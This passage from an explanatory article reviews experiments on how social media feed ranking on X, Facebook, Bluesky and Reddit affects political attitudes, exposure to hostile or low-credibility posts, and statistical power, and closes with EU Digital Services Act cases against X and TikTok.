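A few viral posts pull both averages up. The median post had 933 likes in the algorithmic feed and 40 in the chronological feed, an even wider relative gap than between the averages. Some of this gap exists because posts in the chronological feed are newer and have had less time to collect likes.

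The two feeds also drew on different sources:

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

Posts from news outlets were 58% less frequent in the algorithmic feed. Conservative posts increased more than liberal ones, but even the algorithmic feed had almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, averaged across all participants who ran the extension.

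The algorithmic feed changed the political balance of posts more for Democrats than for Republicans and Independents, yet Democrats' opinions stayed about the same while the other group's shifted. The conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the algorithmic one for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and Independents. The higher share of conservative posts therefore can't explain the shift by itself. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Republicans and Independents were already more open to conservative messages. It may also matter that more of the political posts came from activists and fewer from news organisations.

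Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, doubts that X was trying to persuade anyone. He argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever political content people engage with, and that this content happened to be more conservative in the United States in 2023. The audit by Efstratiou and colleagues is consistent with his view, since the extra reach of right-leaning accounts was associated with more agitating posts and attention from Elon Musk.

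Heavier use of X doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The estimates held up when Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for how much people used X after the switch. This check is rough because the switch itself affected usage.

### How ranking could have a lasting effect

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithmic feed changes whom people follow. Suppose it shows a user a post by a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will stop seeing posts from accounts she doesn't follow, but she will still see his.

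To test this, the researchers examined which accounts 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Switching ranking on led participants to follow conservative activists more, by 0.18 SD (interval 0.05 to 0.32), but did not significantly change how much they followed liberal accounts. Switching it off did not significantly change the types of accounts people followed.

They also looked at the chronological feeds that participants would have seen after the experiment, whichever feed they had been using. Among people who started on the chronological feed, the share of posts by conservative accounts in that feed was 9 percentage points higher for those who had switched to the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because few people ran the extension a second time. But no such difference existed before the experiment, and a chronological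 feed contains only posts from followed accounts, so the new follows are the likely explanation.

The survey answers in the first table show the same pattern. The three groups that had used the algorithmic feed at some point gave similar answers, and the people who had stayed on the chronological feed answered differently.

Nobody in the experiment switched ranking on and then off again. The people who switched it off had already used the algorithmic feed for an unknown length of time, and the initial survey did not cover their views on policy or current events. Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press summary, goes too far in describing the effects as "shown to persist" after people return to a chronological feed. Testing this directly would require a third stage, in which people who had just switched ranking on switched it off again. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense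 University of Madrid, told Science Media Centre Spain that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades.

### People who choose a chronological feed

The asymmetry could also exist because the two experiments involved different kinds of people. Users on the chronological feed had switched away from X's default. They might value control over what they read and react more strongly than most people to posts they didn't ask for. Switching ranking on would then change their opinions, while switching it off would do little to users of the ranked feed, even if ranking had no lasting effects. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, similarly suggested to Science Media Centre Spain that stronger political leanings might influence both the choice of feed and the response to it.

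Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation by giving some participants more weight in the analysis, so that the two groups matched in characteristics such as age and education. The asymmetry remained. They then used similar characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed, and found that people likely to choose it did not respond differently from people unlikely to.

These tests make it less likely that measured characteristics explain the result. But personality was not measured, and the groups were already similar on many of the characteristics that were, such as average age (51.6 and 50.1). The researchers accept that unmeasured differences may contribute to the asymmetry.

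Such differences would not undermine the finding that turning ranking on changed people's opinions, because that comparison included only people who had started on the chronological feed. But those people were only a quarter of the sample, so the differences would limit how widely the finding applies. The experiment also included no new or occasional users of X. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor at the University of Navarra, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain against assuming that other social networks affect their users in the same way.

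### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues compared two whole feeds, so they could not tell which kind of post changed people's opinions. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the ranking of one kind of post on X and left the rest alone. They reported the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and *Science* published it in 2025 under a different title.

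The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's For You feed, sent it to a language model for scoring and rearranged it before it appeared. This took about three seconds when the feed first opened. The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and distrust of other people. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. For example, a post would count if it called the other party traitors, rejected any compromise with it, cheered an attack on its supporters and warned readers to trust nobody.

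The experiment ran for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. In one part of the study, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feeds of a random group of participants. In the other part, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. Each part had its own control group.

| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
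| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure to hostile posts | 91.2% lower | 23.1% higher |
| Warmth towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 2.11 degrees higher | 2.48 degrees lower |
| 95% interval for the change in warmth | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |

Both changes went in the expected direction, which strengthens the case that the posts caused them. But both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. Increasing exposure by 23% also had about as much effect as reducing it by 91%, which is hard to explain if feelings respond in proportion to exposure. The first few extra posts may have mattered most, or the similarity may be a coincidence.

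In short surveys inside the feed, reported anger and sadness fell by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 when the extension moved hostile posts down, and rose by similar amounts when it added more. The differences in emotion were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment.

Engagement did not change significantly either, although the experiment was too small to rule out a considerable change. People reposted 1.07% of posts when hostile posts were added and 0.52% in the control group, but even this doubling was not significant. In a further analysis, people engaged more with political posts than with other posts, but no more with hostile political posts than with milder ones. Ranking by engagement could therefore increase exposure to hostile posts by favouring political posts in general.

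The participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer, agreed to install the extension and had feeds with at least 5% political content. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, notes that they may not represent the general public. He adds that it is unclear how long the effects last or whether they influence voting.

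### Five alternative rankings

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for much longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking systems that might improve relations between political groups. They chose three entries and added two systems of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these systems to the feeds of randomly chosen users on Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample was 9,386 people, including 2,729 who kept the platforms' own rankings.

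| System | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults and outrage down | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives took unexpected positions | Not significant |
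| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | Not significant |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Averaged over all five systems, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt less warm towards their own party.

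All five estimates are reductions in polarization, but they give weaker support than five separate experiments would because the researchers compared every system with the same control group. If that group happened to become unusually polarized, all five systems would appear to reduce polarization. Survey responses also fell from 5,700 just before the election to 3,739 in January, so the evidence for the final months comes from far fewer than 9,386 people. Stray and colleagues found no sign that dropouts differed from those who stayed.

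Of the ten main outcomes the researchers had registered in advance, only three changed significantly: polarization, time spent on the platforms, and an index of users' experiences. Time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. The experience index got worse by 0.038 SD. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of that decline, perhaps because they replaced posts that people valued.

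Support for political violence, empathy between groups and knowledge of the news did not change significantly. The last result is surprising for Add News, which was meant to inform people. Seeing more news evidently doesn't guarantee that people learn more, at least on the questions in the survey. The extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most social media use takes place, so the same systems could have larger effects if applied to a person's whole feed.

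### Beliefs about what other people think

A feed can also change what people believe about each other. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment that William Brady and colleagues ran with 2,000 users of Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders build feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, participants used an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a feed the researchers designed to limit the influence of extreme users.

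The experiment's engagement-based feed comes closer than X's to the ranking that Wu and Huberman had in mind, because it first selected posts by their recent popularity. According to the supplement to *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (*Nature*, 2026), the software started with the posts that had attracted the most engagement across Bluesky in the past 24 hours and the past seven days, then chose those similar to posts each user had engaged with before.

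The engagement-based feed contained about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological feed before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. People who used the engagement-based feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party. They also underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts.

A feed can change people's impressions of what others think without changing their own politics. Suppose one in ten of a user's contacts regularly posts insults about the other party, and those posts get the most reactions. If they fill a third of the feed, the user may reasonably conclude that a third of the contacts feel that way. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports a similar effect in four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Feeds that prioritised engaging posts led people to overestimate how normal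 it was to post moral and emotional political content favouring their own side. This overestimate was linked to stronger intentions to post such content themselves.

On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared. But participants were instructed to log in twice a day and to post, like, share or comment at least three times a week. These minimums could have hidden a fall in activity among people who would otherwise have lost interest.

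### What the attention models leave out

No experiment here changed only the age or only the popularity of the posts people saw.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Main change in attitudes or beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X's whole algorithmic feed, against a chronological one | Policy and news attitudes, by 0.12 SD, when switching ranking on |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Exposure to hostile political posts | Warmth towards the other party, by about 2 degrees |
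| Stray and colleagues | Exposure to constructive, surprising, toxic or news posts | Affective polarization, by 0.027 SD |
| Northwestern University | A personalized feed of popular posts, against a chronological one | Perceived hostility between parties |

The X experiment changed the popularity of the posts in people's feeds, but it also changed the political balance, the sources and the share of posts from strangers. Any of these could have changed opinions, so the result does not show that popularity did.

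The attention models also leave out the variable that Piccardi and colleagues changed, which is the content of posts. Suppose two posts are both ten minutes old and have 200 likes, but one calls the other party's voters traitors and the other is a photograph of a flood. Wu and Huberman's greedy rule gives them the same score. If a platform replaced every post of the first kind in a feed with one of the second, the models would predict no change, although readers might feel warmer towards the other party.

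The amount of attention a feed attracts is a poor guide to its effect on beliefs. In Meta's 2020 experiments, a chronological feed cut time on Facebook by about a fifth without a detectable change in political attitudes. Piccardi and colleagues detected a change in feelings but no clear change in engagement. Even if a model predicted every retweet correctly, researchers would still need to measure readers' beliefs separately.

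Novelty and popularity could still affect beliefs indirectly, by determining which kinds of posts reach people. To test this, researchers would need a pool of posts with the same mix of topics, sources and political leanings for everyone. They could show one random group the newest posts and another the most liked, while checking that the mix stayed the same. They could do this with Bluesky's custom feeds, without the company's involvement. Hiding the like counts from half of each group would also show whether people respond to the posts themselves or to signs that others approve of them.

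### Can these results be squared with Meta's?

The findings on X and Facebook agree where the experiments are most alike. Meta's volunteers and the larger group in the X experiment both switched from a ranked feed to a chronological one, with no detectable effect on political attitudes in either case. The findings differ because the X experiment also switched some users from a chronological feed to a ranked one, which Meta's experiments never tested.

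Gauthier and colleagues think their mechanism, in which a ranked feed influences which accounts people follow, also explains Meta's result. By 2020, most Facebook users had spent years with a ranked feed and could already have followed the pages it recommended. They add that people who left Facebook altogether in a 2018 experiment became less polarized, as one would expect if the accounts they followed caused the effect. But leaving also removes everything else on Facebook, so that experiment can't show whether the followed accounts were responsible.

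One of Meta's results seems to count against this explanation. Nyhan and colleagues did not find stronger effects among people who had joined Facebook more recently, who should have had less time to build up such follows. But X's feed changed what people followed within seven weeks. If Facebook's feed did the same, most of the change would already have happened even for someone who had joined a year earlier.

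The amount of politics in the feeds also differed. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median American Facebook user saw in 2020. In the X experiment, they made up 46.5% of the chronological feed and 50.2% of the algorithmic one. Piccardi and colleagues found an average of 17% among the X users they screened, so the figure depends heavily on the users and the definition. By either estimate, X feeds had more political content for a ranking change to affect than Facebook feeds did.

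Gayo Avello sees the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues as a direct challenge to Meta's findings, while Quattrociocchi told Science Media Centre Spain that it helps to reconcile them. He thinks changing the political leaning of what people see often does little, but changing the amount of hostility has a measurable effect. Sample size can't explain the difference. Stray and colleagues measured a narrowing of 1.5 degrees alongside a fall of 0.027 SD, so a 2-degree change would be very roughly 0.04 SD, and Nyhan and colleagues could have detected an effect half that size.

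One difficulty for Quattrociocchi's explanation is that affective polarization did not measurably change even though Facebook's chronological feed was much less uncivil than the ranked one. But incivility is broader than partisan hostility. It includes, for example, insults about a football referee, which give readers no reason to dislike the opposing party.

The companies, years and rankings also differed. Jennifer Allen and Joshua Tucker, who helped lead the Meta study, warned in a commentary quoted by EurekAlert! that "what is true of Facebook might not be true of TikTok", and that findings about Twitter from four years earlier might not apply to X.

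New users would provide a better test of the competing explanations. Facebook could give a random half of them a chronological feed from their first day. If feed ranking changes opinions by changing which pages people follow, the two halves should gradually come to follow different pages and hold different opinions. If Facebook's feed contains too little politics to matter, their opinions should stay about the same even if they come to follow different pages.

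## Are the effects a measurable societal harm?

An experiment can show that a feed changed people's opinions without showing that anybody is worse off. To call an effect of ranking a measurable societal harm, researchers would have to show that:

1. people have reason to call the outcome harmful;
2. the outcome is more common than it would be under some stated alternative, the baseline;
3. ranking causes the difference;
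4. the difference is large enough to matter across a population.

Suppose a post giving the wrong date for a local election spreads on a platform. People who miss the vote because of it are harmed, whichever party they support. To attribute this harm to ranking, researchers would need to know how many people would have missed the vote with a chronological feed, which they could estimate by assigning feeds at random. If ranking makes three in a hundred voters miss the vote, it could decide a close election, but an effect of three in a million would almost never change the result.

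Whether feed ranking looks harmful or protective can depend on what it is compared with. In Meta's 2020 experiments, Facebook's ranked feed had about 41% less content from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed, but about 44% more than a ranked feed without reshares.

### When is a change of opinion a harm?

The experiment on X that moved some users' opinions 0.12 SD in a conservative direction meets the second and third conditions, but it's not clear that it meets the first. Many conservatives would call the shift an improvement and many liberals would call it damage, and the data can't show who is right. People also change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing an argument they hadn't considered. The shift would be a harm if the new opinions rested on falsehoods or led people to hurt others, but the experiment didn't test for either.

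One can object that undisclosed influence by a platform is a harm whichever way it pushes opinion. Readers of a newspaper's endorsement know its source and can allow for the paper's politics. Users of X can't do this with their feeds because they can't tell which posts they would have seen under different ranking weights. A single company also chooses the ranking for people of every political leaning, and a new owner could push opinion the other way, so conservatives and liberals both have reason to object, even if one side benefits now.

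This argument can't rest on influence alone, because every feed has some influence. A chronological feed, for example, favours whoever posts most often. The objection has to be to the secrecy, so the relevant evidence would include how much a platform discloses as well as how far opinions move. X discloses more than most platforms but is far from open, since it has published its ranking weights but not its live ranking model.

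### Political posts that users say they don't want

When the harm being measured is exposure to unwanted posts, users decide what counts as harm. Smitha Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users about their feeds in February 2023 for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed, covering the page so that the person couldn't read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. They also rated the author's emotions and their own, and answered questions about partisanship and hostility for political tweets.

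| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's view of the other side after a tweet | −0.17 SD |
| Reader's view of own side after a tweet | +0.08 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
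| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

All these differences were statistically significant. The standard deviations measure how much answers varied in the chronological feed, so they aren't comparable with the 0.12 SD shift in opinions on X.

Across all tweets, users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked selection, which made them feel both happier and angrier. Political tweets were the only ones they liked less in the ranked feed. This supports the criticism that the ranking served users badly on politics, but not the broader claim that it gave them a feed they disliked.

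The paired feeds make it likely that ranking caused the difference in content, but Milli and colleagues point out that ranking also influences whom people follow, so it affected the chronological feed too. Their participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national election survey. Participants also had to consider tweets they might normally have scrolled past. The researchers asked about their feelings right after each tweet, and those feelings may fade within hours.

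Milli and colleagues then simulated a possible remedy. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets out of about 20. The resulting feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's. But almost all of the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

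If society benefits when people hear from their opponents, giving people what they ask for could therefore reduce one possible harm while increasing another. The test was limited because Twitter's ranking had already picked about half of the 20 tweets. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts from the other side.

### Posts that conflict with users' values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, compared the feeds of 715 American X users with the users' stated values. They collected each user's For You and Following feeds in September and October 2024 and used a language model to label the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. They then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to be promoted in the For You feed.

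A rank correlation measured how well the values in posts matched each user's own. It is 1 if the user's most important values are also the most common or most promoted ones, in the same order, and −1 if the order is reversed. The average was 0.30 for posts by the accounts that people followed and −0.15 for the values that ranking promoted. People had mostly chosen accounts that shared their values, but X's software tended to favour the posts that fitted those values less well.

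The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). A second study by the same team found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) and a slight agreement for Republicans (0.04). X's ranking promoted posts that expressed tradition and conformity to rules, and demoted posts about caring for others.

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For posts they replied to, the correlations were close to zero, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. X's 2023 formula gave a predicted reply 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If a user replies to posts that annoy her, the software may show her more of them, and she may then reply to those too.

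There is little evidence for this loop. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded reactions, and the researchers had value labels for 961 reactions by 149 people. If replies made up the same share of the labeled reactions, the finding about replies is based on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. X later reduced the weight of replies in its ranking, which could provide one, because the mismatch should shrink if replies were driving it.

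The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates the result. It says the study found that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they find palatable, but likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, showed the opposite pattern.

Users may also want to see some posts that conflict with their values. Someone who cares little for tradition may still want to know what traditionalists think. Milli and colleagues asked people directly about each tweet, so their study is better evidence of unwanted content. Michael Bernstein, the senior author of the values study, told Stanford HAI that feeds should not "obsequiously feed us only content we agree with". His team has built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds by users' stated values, though Epstein concedes that it could echo users' tastes.

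### Links to low-credibility sources

Falsehoods can hurt people who never see them, for example if a reader skips a vaccine and infects a neighbour. Corsi (2023), in *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content*, examined about 2.7 million tweets on COVID-19 and climate change from two weeks in January 2023. Of these, 87,769 linked to websites that outside raters consider unreliable, and 187,643 to reliable ones.

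Popular tweets and large accounts get more views whatever they link to. Corsi therefore sorted the tweets into 16 groups, using four levels each of engagement and follower count, and drew 1,000 balanced samples from them. On average, low-credibility tweets got 19.2% more impressions than high-credibility ones on COVID-19 and 95.8% more on climate change.

Most of the difference came from the group with the highest engagement and the most followers. Broad groups control for audience size least well there, because the top quarter by followers could include both an account with 50,000 followers and one with 20 million. If the unreliable outlets in that group had larger audiences than the others, they would have got more impressions under any ranking.

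Matching tweets on engagement also makes the result hard to interpret. If two tweets each get 100 reactions, one from 10,000 impressions and the other from 5,000, Twitter may have pushed the first harder. Or the first tweet's viewers may have been half as likely to react, so it needed twice as many views to reach 100 reactions. Corsi can't separate these explanations because there was no chronological feed to compare with. The result therefore shows a difference in exposure between two kinds of tweet, but doesn't establish amplification.

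The ratings also apply to whole websites, so a story gets the same label whether it is true or false. For example, the most-viewed low-credibility tweet in Corsi's top group linked to a *Daily Mail* story about an army unit monitoring critics of lockdown.

In the 2024 election data that Li and Gao used, before any matching, the average low-credibility tweet got only a third as many impressions as the average high-credibility tweet. Corsi's finding can still hold for tweets with similar engagement, but it doesn't mean that unreliable sources dominate what people see.

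### Making likes count only when replies are likely

Li and Gao argue that the problem is adding up the predicted reactions, because a tweet expected to get few replies can still rank highly if it is expected to get many likes and reposts. They regard likes and reposts as quick reactions, and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. Among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of all replies, reposts and quotes for low-credibility tweets, compared with 46% for high-credibility ones.

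Their proposed remedy multiplies the ordinary score by a gate between 0 and 1:

new score = ordinary score × 1 / (1 + exp(−(R − θ) / s))

R is the part of the score that comes from predicted replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, and s sets how gradually the gate opens. A tweet keeps half of its score when R equals θ. For example, if θ is 2 and s is 1, two tweets that the ordinary formula scores equally, at 4, can end up with different scores. A tweet that gets 3 of its 4 points from replies and quotes keeps 73% of its score and ends with 2.9, while one that gets only 1 point from them keeps 27% and ends with 1.1.

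Li and Gao tested the gate in a simulation of X's 2023 ranking system, calibrated with data from the 2024 election. It reduced low-credibility tweets' share of exposure by 5.0% with a threshold of 1 and by 8.1% with a threshold of 2. The larger cut would lower a 22% share to about 20%. When they changed the weights without a gate, 74% of the 2,083 sets they tried shifted exposure towards low-credibility tweets, and the weights X published in August 2026 made no significant difference.

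High-credibility tweets already got more exposure than low-credibility tweets on the platform, and the gate increases that difference. Li and Gao describe this as narrowing the gap between the two kinds of source, but they define the gap as low-credibility exposure minus high-credibility exposure, which was already negative and becomes more so.

One of their own results makes the explanation doubtful. When they set the weights for likes and reposts to zero, quick reactions could no longer substitute for anything else in the score, but the reduction was only 6.9% of the gate's. Under the 2023 weights, predicted replies already supplied about four-fifths of a typical low-credibility tweet's score. The gate probably works mainly by penalizing a low reply forecast much more severely than the ordinary formula does.

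A reply is also doubtful evidence that someone has thought about a post. Epstein and colleagues found that replies matched people's values less well than likes did, and suggested that some replies are confrontational. A gate that rewards posts for expected replies could then promote the ones people most want to argue with.

The gate also does not pick out falsehoods. Li and Gao had a language model rate the claims in 400 tweets, and the gate moved the misleading ones down slightly less than the rest. They found the same pattern in 851 tweets with Community Notes, which are corrections written by X's users.

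These results come from a simulation. The rebuilt ranker had far less information about each tweet than the real one, and a formula, rather than real feeds, assigned exposure. The results give a platform reason to test the gate on live users, but they don't measure what X's current system does. Neither Li and Gao nor Corsi measured whether users believed what they saw.

### How large is a small effect?

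In the feed experiments, the effects on opinions and feelings range from about 0.03 SD (the average fall in affective polarization across five alternative rankings) to about 0.12 SD (the shift on X). The table shows what shifts of these sizes mean for the average person and how many people an experiment needs to detect them, assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

| | 0.12 SD | 0.03 SD |
| --- | --- | --- |
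| New position of a person who starts at the 50th percentile | About the 55th | About the 51st |
| People needed per group, simple comparison | 1,100 | 17,400 |
| People needed per group, with a good baseline survey | 390 | 6,300 |

The second row assumes that researchers compare the average answers of two equal groups and want 80% power, meaning that four out of five such experiments would find a significant result if the effect were real. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is:

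n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect a quarter of the size takes 16 times as many people.

A baseline survey lowers these numbers because most of the variation in people's answers was there before the experiment. Someone who rates the other party at 10 degrees in September will probably give it a low rating in December too, whatever feed she uses. If researchers know her first answer, they can subtract the part of her second answer that it predicts. This leaves 1 − ρ² of the original variation, where ρ is the correlation between the two surveys. A correlation of 0.8 leaves 36%, which gives the numbers in the last row, while a correlation of 0.5 would leave 75%.

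A simple comparison of groups as small as those that started on X's chronological feed would detect a true effect of 0.12 SD only about 55% of the time. The published interval is about a quarter narrower than a simple comparison would give, probably because the researchers adjusted for what they already knew about the participants.

A small average shift can also result from a large change in a small group. For example, a shift of 0.12 SD could come from 6% of people moving by two standard deviations while the rest did not change.

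Even a shift of 0.03 SD could matter when people must make a yes-or-no choice. It would move about 1.2% of people across a dividing line in the middle of the scale. In a referendum, this would change the margin by 2.4 percentage points, or by about half a point if only a fifth of voters used the platform. Some referendums are decided by smaller margins. But this estimate assumes that a change in survey answers becomes an equal change in votes, and the experiment on X found no significant effect on partisanship.

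### Do small effects add up?

Suppose a feed shifts opinion by 0.03 SD every month. If nothing fades, the total after a year is 0.36 SD, which would move the average person to about the 64th percentile. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, the total never passes 0.06 SD. Researchers can't distinguish these two cases with an experiment that lasts a month or two unless they go back to the participants later.

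Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If ranking shifts half of a feed's users 0.1 SD to the left and the other half 0.1 SD to the right, average opinion stays the same while the two halves move 0.2 SD further apart. A study that reported only the average would miss this divergence, which many people would consider the real harm.

Milli and colleagues think the effects they found could grow if people learn to post what gets ranked highly. They think the effects could also fade, since the longer experiments on Facebook detected no change in affective polarization.

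### How European law treats ranking

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires large online services to address risks before harm is proven. Bekavac and Mayer explain that, under Articles 34 and 35, services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" they create. These include risks to elections, public debate, public health and children, and the law names the design of recommender systems as a factor in them.

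Other articles of the EU's Digital Services Act are relevant to the argument about undisclosed influence. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main inputs to their recommendations in plain language, and Article 38 requires the largest ones to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling the user. Article 40 lets approved researchers request data that the platforms don't publish.

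A platform can therefore break the law by failing to examine a risk properly, even if nobody has measured any damage. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, made this kind of accusation against TikTok. According to its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the feed keeps recommending whatever a user interacts with, even material about sadness, isolation or body image. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the finding has implications for other large platforms with similar feeds. The finding isn't final, and TikTok can contest it.

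### The Commission's cases against X

In December 2023 the Commission opened a broad investigation of X. One part ended on 5 December 2025 with a fine of €120 million, the first under the act, for three breaches unrelated to how X ranks posts. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists the deceptive use of paid blue checkmarks and an inadequate public record of advertisements among them. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports the third, insufficient access to data for researchers. This breach is indirectly relevant here because outsiders need such data to measure exposure.

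X has offered to fix the breaches and has also challenged the decision in court. In July 2026 the Commission accepted the company's proposed corrections, according to Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026). Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026) that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's attempt to have the case annulled at the EU's General Court.

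The case about ranking is separate and still open. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission extended its 2023 investigation to ask whether X had managed the risks of its recommender systems, including its switch to a system based on Grok (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026, as reproduced by IT-Online). On the same day, the Commission opened a new investigation into Grok itself, after people had used it to make sexualized images of real people, including children.

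Commission officials described the November finding against TikTok as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*), so the regulators had made no such finding against X by then. On 3 December, Vergnolle (2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*) still treated the Grok investigation as a test the Commission had yet to pass.

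A decision against X over its recommender would establish that the company had neglected its duties, but not how many people the ranking had harmed.
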